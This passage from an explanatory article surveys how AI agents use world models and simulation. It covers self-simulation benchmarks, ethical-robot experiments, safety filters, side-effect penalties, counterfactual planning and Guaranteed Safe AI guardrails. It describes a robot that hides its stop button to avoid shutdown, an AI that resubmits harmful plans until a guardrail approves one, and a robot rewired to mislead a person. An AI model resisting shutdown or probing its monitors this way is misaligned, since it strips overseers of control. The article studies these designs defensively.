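| Neutral text of the same length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
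| Own simulations, attached to the wrong actions | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True outcomes, with success and failure swapped | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |

True outcomes helped and misleading ones did harm, so the models clearly used the notes. The models' own simulations made almost no difference because they mostly contained mistakes or information already reflected in the ratings.

Llama made the mistakes. When it simulated impossible actions, it described 86% of them as if they had worked. In one case, the agent was already standing at a garbage can and could see the CD it needed. Without a simulation, Llama correctly gave its highest rating to picking up the CD. It then simulated going to the garbage can, and described arriving and finding the CD. This raised the rating of that useless move from 6.82 to 7.47, which was higher than the rating for picking up the CD.

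The two larger models described only about a quarter of the impossible actions as working. But they were more likely to notice that an action was impossible when they had already given it the lowest rating, and so didn't need the simulation to rule it out. They noticed more than 80% of the time in those cases, compared with 62% in others.

Simulations from a better-informed model did help. Llama's accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it used Qwen's simulations instead of its own, but Llama's simulations lowered the accuracy of both larger models.

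### Why whole games gave a different result

Chen and Chen then had the two larger models play 134 new games from start to finish, with a limit of 40 steps per game. The agent now had to propose its own actions, and it rated up to four at each step.

| How the agent chose | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Took its first choice without rating any actions | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Rated actions without notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
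| Rated actions with a note on their purpose | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| Rated actions with a reminder of what it last saw there | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| Rated actions with its own simulations | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Rated actions with true outcomes | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Self-simulation raised Qwen's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as the true outcomes did. Yet the simulations were often wrong. When Qwen went somewhere because it had predicted the target object would be there, it was right only 32% of the time. Without simulation, a first visit found the object 16% of the time, so Qwen's guesses about where people keep things were still useful.

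The simulations also reminded the agent of what it had already seen. Without notes, it often searched the same shelves twice because the relevant fact was hard to find in a long history. A simulation of going back to a shelf repeated what was on it, so the agent wasted fewer moves. The reminder notes contained no predictions but still produced two thirds of Qwen's gain. When Chen and Chen attached the simulations to the wrong actions, success fell to 76.1%, so the extra text alone didn't explain the improvement.

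This explains how self-simulation can fail to improve single decisions and still help over a whole game. A full game gives an agent much more time to lose track of what it has seen. At least half of the single decisions came within the first three steps, when there was little to forget. Their situations also came from games that the planning program had played, with some random moves added, so the models weren't dealing with the results of their own earlier moves.

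Simulation raised Gemma's success by six points compared with rating actions without notes, but Gemma did no better than when it took its first choice. The gain mostly made up for the harm done by rating the actions.

### Training models to predict

If self-simulation fails because the model has no new information, training a separate simulator should help. *Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for small agents that answer questions by searching the web. One trained model predicts what a search or web page would return, and another estimates whether the resulting line of research will lead to a correct answer. The system searches a tree of predicted results and carries out only the action it chooses.

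On GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools, Seer raised the accuracy of an agent based on Qwen3.5-4B from 13.6% to 41.7%. With the larger Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 50.5%. In a preliminary comparison across several benchmarks, the agents did no better when they simulated and scored outcomes themselves. The 4B agent averaged 8.3% alone, 8.0% with self-simulation and 18.8% with Seer.

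This agrees with Llama's gain from reading Qwen's simulations. But Zhou and colleagues also trained the evaluator on real research histories labelled by whether they ended in a correct answer, so much of the improvement may come from the evaluator's better judgement.

Another approach is to train the agent itself to predict. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict what a computer system would return after an action. They then tested it as an agent on seven benchmarks, with no further training:

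| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday computer work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday computer work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software tools) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

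The last three benchmarks came from areas that the prediction training hadn't covered. The researchers attribute the gains to a habit of predicting before acting, and the higher share of correct predictions supports this. But the training also gave the model practice in reasoning, following instructions and handling long texts. Chen and Chen cite two studies that replaced the correct predictions in this kind of training with mismatched or meaningless ones and still found much of the gain. The table includes no such control, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning to predict.

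An agent can also practise inside a trained simulator, as in Dyna and Dreamer. The Qwen Team trained a search agent entirely in invented worlds, where the simulated search engine was instructed to give incomplete answers. The agent's score on WideSearch rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6. The simulator's instructions mattered a lot. In a similar experiment with software tools, practice raised scores on both benchmarks when the simulator had special instructions, but slightly lowered one of the scores when it didn't.

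### Predicting what a change would do

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including the two strongest in these studies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

The benchmark uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations expand, trade and fight. The researchers can save a game, change one thing, such as how much gold a civilisation has, and continue the game with and without the change. Comparing the two versions shows the effect of the change, apart from some random variation. The benchmark therefore tests both ordinary forecasts and predictions about interventions, which a planner needs.

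To score the size of a predicted effect, Li and colleagues use

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the true effects).

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting that nothing will change scores 0. If extra gold raises a civilisation's later score by 10 points and a model predicts a rise of 25, the prediction scores 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

In the main setting, all eleven models scored below 0. Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, while Sol scored −0.60. Random variation in the game limits the best achievable score to about 0.39. Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but they tended to change their forecasts too much. They changed them about as much for placebo edits, which should make hardly any difference, as for real ones.

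Some predictions were too large and others too small, so the errors could easily change which option looked best. Models that forecast well could still make these errors. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities such as population, but most of the others were better at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect.

More knowledge and a more explicit simulation both improved Sol's predictions. Its score for effect size rose from −0.60 to 0.13 when it had tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. In a smaller test, its predictions also improved when it wrote a program to simulate the game and ran it 50 times.

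Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's advice helped another agent, which used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, play the game. They compared the agent's plans after advice with plans it had reviewed by itself. Advice from Sol and Opus 5 raised the civilisation's score by an average of 1.40 and 1.28 points, while advice from another copy of Flash-Next raised it by 0.19 and advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66. Kimi had forecast the game better than Sol but was worse at inferring hidden facts about the other civilisations. With only four advisers, this is weak evidence about which skills matter. The small gain from the Flash-Next copy fits the finding that simulation from a model with the same knowledge adds little.

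In one game, the agent had treated a possible loss of cities as certain. Opus 5 corrected this and told it to spend its remaining gold defending one city, which saved two cities. In another game, Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the civilisation's research suffered.

### When simulation is worth its cost

A simulation can improve a choice only by changing it. Let g be the chance that simulating turns a wrong choice into a right one, and h the chance that it does the opposite. If a right choice is worth V more than a wrong one, and the simulation costs c, simulating is worthwhile when

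(g − h)V > c.

For single decisions in ALFWorld, g − h was about zero when the AI simulated outcomes itself, so the simulation wasn't worth any effort. When it was given the true outcomes, g − h was between 0.08 and 0.11. Checking the true outcome before choosing would be worthwhile if the value of a right choice were more than roughly 9 to 12 times the effort of checking. A programmer can often check with little effort by running a change on a copy of the software.

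With self-simulation, Qwen took an average of 13.7 steps and wrote up to about 55 simulations per game. It won 12 more of the 134 games than it did without notes, or one extra win for roughly every 600 simulations. With reminders and no simulations, it won eight more games than without notes. The remaining four extra wins took over 1,800 simulations each, and a difference of four games could easily be chance. If an agent keeps forgetting what it has seen, its developers should probably improve its notes before adding a simulator.

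An agent can also save effort by simulating only when it is unsure. In Mei and colleagues' system, the model proposes several actions only if it is unsure about its first choice, and removes near-duplicates before simulating the rest. This works if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. In ALFWorld, Llama's ratings distinguished possible from impossible actions no better than chance, so a model like that might skip the simulations that would help most.

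Simulation can help most when real attempts are expensive or hard to undo, as with the vase. Seer, for example, uses extra computation on the user's own machine to avoid paying for searches it will discard. But a high V also makes a misleading simulation more harmful. If h is greater than g, the agent loses more by simulating as V rises.

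## Can simulated outcomes keep an agent from causing harm?

An agent can use simulation just to reject dangerous actions and leave the rest of the decision to another program or a person. The evaluator can then be simpler, because it has to recognise harm but doesn't have to compare all the outcomes. The agent still needs good predictions, and when it rejects an action, it has to do something else instead.

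### A robot that simulates rescues

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a simulator that they called a *consequence engine*. The robot's ordinary controller drove it towards a goal. Every half second, the engine took these steps:

1. Find the position and heading of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. Simulate about 30 possible moves, each for 10 seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps going straight.
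3. Score the danger to the robot and to each person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, allow the moves that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, take the move that is least dangerous for the person.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second was long enough for all 30 moves. In the researchers' example, a person is walking towards a hole:

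| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

Two moves are completely safe for the robot, but it goes forward and to the right, because colliding slowly with the person will turn them away from the hole.

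The test used a second robot in place of the person and a marked square in place of the hole. When the first robot was alone, it avoided the square every time. When the second robot headed for the square, the first robot always left its course, turned the second robot away, and then continued to its own goal.

Then they sent two robots towards the hole at the same time. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved at least one about 58% of the time and both 9%. Create Digital, an engineering news site, counts 14 runs in which the rescuer saved neither. In some of these, it could easily have reached one robot but dithered between the two. Winfield (2025) explains in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that the engine could change its decision every half second. Small differences in starting position and timing sometimes helped, because the engine then detected danger to one robot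 first.

The engine made each decision with no memory of the last one. This had an advantage, since its predictions became more accurate as it got closer to the robot it was rescuing. But a rescue takes several seconds, so an agent that keeps reconsidering may never complete one. The researchers chose not to add a rule for choosing between the two robots because they thought it needed ethical grounds, not engineering ones. However, picking one at random and sticking with that choice would have favoured neither robot, and would probably have saved more of them.

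*An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes four later experiments in which a humanoid robot protected a stand-in for a person in much the same way.

An agent can also check a whole task before starting it. In *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents* (Hübner, Burattini and colleagues, 2025), an agent simulates its own program, taking its preferred action at every step. It looks for problems such as a forbidden state, a missed deadline or a return to an earlier state, which would mean it was stuck in a loop. This takes little computation because the agent follows one course of events instead of a branching tree. If it foresees a problem, it declines the goal or searches among the other actions its programmer listed. The basic version assumes a perfect model of the agent's surroundings.

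### Changing one line of code

The evaluator in such a robot is easy to change. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, set up a game with two buttons, one right and one wrong. A humanoid robot knew which was which, and a second robot played a person who didn't. The first robot could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either button. It predicted where the person would end up after each action, assuming that she would go wherever it pointed. It then scored her predicted position with

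q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is her distance from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and 0.999 a metre away from it. The robot calculated a score for its own position in the same way. The three versions of the robot differed in one line, which determined what it maximised:

| Robot | What it maximises | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The person's score | Pointed at the right button if she was heading for the wrong one |
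| Competitive | Its own score | Walked to the right button itself, whatever she did |
| Aggressive | Minus the person's score | Pointed at the wrong button if she was heading for the right one |

All three used the same world model, so improving a robot's ability to predict people also improves its ability to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer. They concluded that preventing misuse needs laws as well as engineering. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield also doubts whether driverless cars and other safety-critical robots should make ethical decisions at all. In 2025, he wrote that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use.

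### Acting before it is too late

A simulation may show an accident too late for the agent to prevent it. A *safety filter* identifies in advance the states from which harm is unavoidable, and overrides the agent before it enters one.

Suppose the delivery robot is moving along a row of tiles towards the vase. At each step, it can change its speed by one tile per step before it moves. If its speed is 3 and it brakes as hard as it can, it still travels 2 + 1 = 3 tiles. If the vase is three tiles away, the robot will hit it, even though nothing has broken yet.

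Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state s, here the distance to the vase, with failure at 0. The filter then calculates

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)},

where the maximum is over the states s′ that the agent can reach with its next action. V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best to stay safe from now on. When V(s) is 0, harm is unavoidable.

Suppose the robot is six tiles from the vase at speed 3, and its planner selects the action that keeps that speed. The robot would then be three tiles away at speed 3, where V is 0, so the filter makes it brake instead. Braking leaves it four tiles away at speed 2, and it can then stop three tiles from the vase. A check of only the next state would have allowed the planner's action, because the vase would still be whole.

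This calculation doesn't include a goal, unlike a reach-avoid condition, so the same filter can screen actions from any planner or policy, or from a person with a remote control.

### Filters for learned models

It is much harder to write a formula for when an open bag of sweets is about to spill than for a stopping distance. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore built a filter from a learned world model. They recorded a robot arm handling a bag of Skittles 1,300 times, including 150 demonstrations with spills, and labelled the images in which sweets had fallen out. They trained a classifier to recognise spills from the latent states, which gave them ℓ. They then computed V inside the world model, without causing any more real spills.

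They tried the filter on a policy trained to lift the bag by its closed end. The bag's opening was sealed during training, so the policy had no examples of that lift causing a spill. Without the filter, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4, and in 3 of these only one sweet fell out. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled a single sweet in 15 trials both with and without it.

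In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one example, V indicated at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, that failure was unavoidable. The classifier didn't detect the failure until step 28, when the blocks had fallen.

A filter can only prevent accidents that its model predicts. This filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but failed on M&M's bags, which were stiffer. Even the pictures in a rollout can be misleading. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model trained without any examples of a car entering a certain danger zone. When they simulated the car driving in, the model predicted that it would jump to somewhere safe.

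Seo and colleagues train several predictors and treat any state on which the predictors disagree strongly as a failure. Their safety filter then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers.

| Task | Failures without filter | Latent filter | Latent filter with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a bag of sweets (real arm, weak policy) | 73% | 27% | Not tested |
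| Lifting a block from between two others (simulated) | 36% | 20% | Not tested |
| Pulling the middle block from a stack (simulated) | 41% | 30% | 20% |

In the last task, the uncertainty check also raised the share of unfinished attempts from 1% to 8%.

Predictors can agree and still be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that drove onto a slippery patch and went 1.5 times as fast as its model predicted. All the predictors had learned from normal driving, so they agreed on the wrong prediction and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the next camera image. If recent predictions have been poor, the filter considers a wider range of states around the next predicted state and acts on the worst of them.

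In 480 test runs of the filter, a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the filter prevented twice as many failures as its best competitor. But it detects errors in its model only after a prediction has failed. That still helps a car that is some distance from an obstacle, but it is too late if a robot's first bad prediction leads it to break a vase.

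These filters guard against a fixed set of failures. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new failure with an image while the robot is running. The filter then avoids latent states too similar to that image. It therefore depends on the model's measure of similarity, which can be unreliable when planners use it to measure distance to a goal.

### Filters for language models

Many safety systems for language models check the text of a request or answer and refuse if it looks dangerous. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) points out that refusing to act can itself cause harm. For example, an agent driving towards an obstacle at high speed has to steer to avoid a crash.

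A small language model, trained on the outcomes of simulated drives and shopping trips, learned to estimate V from written descriptions of a scene and to suggest a safe action when the proposed one is dangerous. When this model did all the steering, it reached the goal safely in 77% of simulated drives. A filter with exact information about the scene did so in 85%, and GPT-5 with minimal thinking did so in 40%.

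Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Adding a recovery policy barely improved its results, because the monitor gave its warnings too late. Their own filter learned jointly when to intervene and how to recover, so it intervened while recovery was still possible.

It still recognised only 56% of the proposed actions that led to failure, because it overestimated how well it could recover. It also needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in harm, and no such simulator exists for many of the tasks language models perform.

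### Penalties for side effects

Somebody has to tell a filter what counts as harm, and an owner who mentions the vase may forget the carpet. *Side-effect penalties* are an attempt to cover harms that nobody has listed. The agent maximises

task score − β × (difference between the predicted state and a baseline state),

where β sets the size of the penalty. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the baseline is often what would happen if the agent took no action.

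Suppose a vase is on a conveyor belt and will fall off the end. The robot earns 10 points for taking it off the belt and loses 5 if the vase's condition differs from the baseline. There are at least three ways to choose the baseline:

| Baseline | Take the vase off and leave it | Take it off, then put it back to fall |
|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| What would have happened if the robot had never acted | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 |
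| What would happen if the robot did nothing from now on, checked at every step | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 − 5 = 0 |

With the second baseline, the robot collects its points for rescuing the vase and then puts the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so breaking it removes the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls this fault *offsetting*.

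Comparing outcomes with the starting state avoids offsetting here but causes *interference*, in which the agent prevents changes that have nothing to do with it. If the owner is about to eat an apple, the robot will lose points once the apple is gone, so it has a reason to hide the apple.

The third baseline, called *stepwise inaction*, avoids both faults. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it whole, so the robot incurs a new penalty if it puts the vase back. The robot is not penalized when the owner eats the apple, because the owner would eat it whether or not the robot acted.

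However, doing nothing may have terrible results. If the robot is already rolling towards a vase, it will hit the vase unless it brakes. The crash is then part of the baseline, so the robot isn't penalized for it. A car has the same problem. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests "following the road" as a better baseline, but notes that such baselines are hard to define without referring to a particular task. Another possible baseline, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* attributes to Kosoy, is how well an agent would do if it always handed its decisions to a person. This avoids a careless default but requires predicting what the person would do.

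The designer also has to choose how to measure the difference. If the agent pays only for making the baseline state impossible to reach, it pays the same for breaking one vase as for breaking ten. *Relative reachability* instead looks at every possible state x and adds up how much harder the agent has made it to reach:

penalty = average over all x of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0).

Here b is the baseline state, s is the predicted state, and R is 1 for a state the agent can reach at once, less for one that takes longer, and 0 for one it can't reach. Each additional broken vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty keeps rising. But the calculation covers every pair of states, which means 16 million pairs for the delivery robot's 4,000 states. It also treats all states equally, so losing a view of the garden counts as much as losing a vase if both put the same number of states out of reach.

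Agents can also learn which actions are irreversible. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a method that learns this from the order of events in recordings. For example, whole vases often break, but broken vases never become whole again.

Penalties of this kind have had mixed results with language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do each other favours, some of which risked damaging an absent team's work. Of these risky favours, 43.9% were harmful. A penalty for harming the absent team cut this to 24.1%, but agents also granted fewer requests (70.5%, down from 77.5%). One version of an alternative gave agents automatic reports of errors that their earlier changes had caused. With these reports, 20.7% of risky favours were harmful, and agents granted 87% of requests. This information about real consequences worked better than the penalty,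 but agents received it only after the first errors.

### Planning in a deliberately false world

All the designs above use the most accurate world model available, but Koen Holtman's *counterfactual planning* uses one that is deliberately false in one respect. The agent learns a model of the real world, and its designer then builds a second, altered model from it. The agent finds the best action in the altered model and carries it out in the real world.

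Holtman's main example is a stop button. Suppose the owner presses the delivery robot's button on 30% of trips, before the robot has done anything, and a stopped trip scores 0. An uninterrupted trip by the long route scores 7.8. The robot could hide the button first, which takes time and lowers its score by 0.5 points.

| Model used for planning | Leave the button alone | Hide the button |
|---|---|---|
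| Accurate: pressing the button stops the robot | 0.7 × 7.8 = 5.46 | 7.8 − 0.5 = 7.3 |
| Altered: pressing the button does nothing | 7.8 | 7.8 − 0.5 = 7.3 |

With the accurate model, the robot hides the button. With the altered one, it leaves the button alone.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let V be the value of an uninterrupted trip, p the chance that the owner presses the button, and c the cost of hiding it. With the accurate model, hiding the button changes the expected score by

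(V − c) − (1 − p)V = pV − c,

so the robot does it whenever c is less than pV. With the altered model, the change is (V − c) − V = −c. The benefit pV has disappeared because the designer cut the causal link between the button and the trip. However valuable the trip is, the robot has no reason to pay anything to hide the button. In the real world the button still works, because it acts on the robot's motors or its program directly, without going through the planner.

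The robot has no reason to protect the button either, so it may cut the button's cable if the quickest route runs over it. The TI-ignoring agent on the diamond grid was similarly indifferent to correction.

Other people's reactions can also bring back the incentive. In the altered model, the owner presses the button, sees that the robot keeps going and may then pull out its battery. If the model predicts this, the robot has a reason to keep the owner away from the button. The designer could make the battery irrelevant too, but would then have to anticipate whatever the owner might try next. Holtman accepts that the method removes direct incentives but not automatically all indirect ones.

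A robot that plans as if nobody can stop it doesn't prepare for being stopped. It might carry a heavy box down the stairs in a way that is safe only if it isn't stopped partway. To change what the stop button does in the robot's model, the designer has to find where the model represents the button, which is hard if the model consists of unlabelled latent states.

Holtman uses the same approach for other safety mechanisms. One is a terminal through which people can improve the agent's reward function while it runs. Another is a question-answering system that plans as if its answers would have no effect on the world, so it has no incentive to choose an answer because of what readers will do with it.

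### Proving that a plan is safe

In 2024, davidad, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others proposed *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a family of designs with three parts:

- a **world model** that predicts the effects of the AI's actions,
- a **safety specification** that states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable,
- a **verifier** that checks a proof that the AI's plan meets the specification in the world model.

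The AI that proposes the plan doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the verifier rejects faulty proofs. The guarantee can also be a probability. For example, the owner might require at most a 1% risk of breakage. According to the delivery robot's model, the long route just meets this requirement, but the short route, with a 10% risk, does not. ARIA, a British research agency, has funded work on this approach under the name Safeguarded AI.

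The main objection is that the proof is about the model, and nobody has an adequate model of the real world. How much this matters depends on how errors add up. Suppose that at each step, the model's probability for any event is wrong by at most η. Over T steps, the error in the probability of harm is then at most Tη, so

real risk ≤ proven risk + Tη.

If the model's error per step, η, is 0.001 and the trip has 20 steps, a risk of 1% proven in the model means a real risk of at most 3%. If the trip has 1,000 steps, the limit is above 100%, so the proof guarantees nothing, though the real risk may still be low. Nobody knows η for a robot in a busy house.

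Supporters can answer that a model doesn't have to predict everything. It can give a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and the verifier can check the worst case in that range. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple, safe controller if they differ. This approach is plausible for a machine with a limited job in a well-understood setting, and for software, where the program's own rules are an exact model of what it will do. It is much less plausible for an AI that gives advice to millions of people, because the model would have to predict how those people will respond, and the specification would have to define harm to them.

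The working filters fall far short of such guarantees. Nakamura and colleagues say their filter has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and V can all contain errors. Cao and Bansal prove that, with the settings from the tomato experiment, there is at least a 75% chance that prediction errors exceed their filter's allowance on no more than about 45% of steps over a long run. This guarantee assumes that the run resembles the ones they used to set the limits, and it covers only prediction errors, not how often tomatoes spill.

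Bengio's Scientist AI, the system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals, could act as a guardrail without a formal proof. When another AI proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the action's probability of causing harm, and the guardrail would block it if the estimate was above a fixed threshold. By 2026, this work had produced detailed training proposals and the proven limit on dangerous estimators, but an unintentional error in an estimate could still let a harmful action through.

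The guardrail's decision also depends on how it handles disagreement between theories. Suppose a theory with 90% probability predicts a 0.1% risk of harm from an action, and a theory with 10% probability predicts a 5% risk. The weighted average is 0.59%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% allows the action. A more cautious guardrail could use the highest risk predicted by any reasonably likely theory, and would block the action. But the more theories it counts as reasonably likely, the more harmless actions it will block.

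The other AI may also keep proposing harmful plans until the guardrail approves one. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, an AI that submits 1,000 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. An AI that can learn from the rejections could have a higher chance. The guardrail therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or shut the AI down after repeated rejections.

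A guardrail can be more effective if it has access to what the agent plans to do next. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained networks to predict the next five moves of agents playing Sokoban. For MuZero, which searches with a learned model, the networks predicted all five moves correctly 40% of the time when given the current position and move, and 87% of the time when also given the rollout that MuZero had explored most. For agents without an explicit planner, adding the internal activity of the agent's own network improved predictions only moderately.
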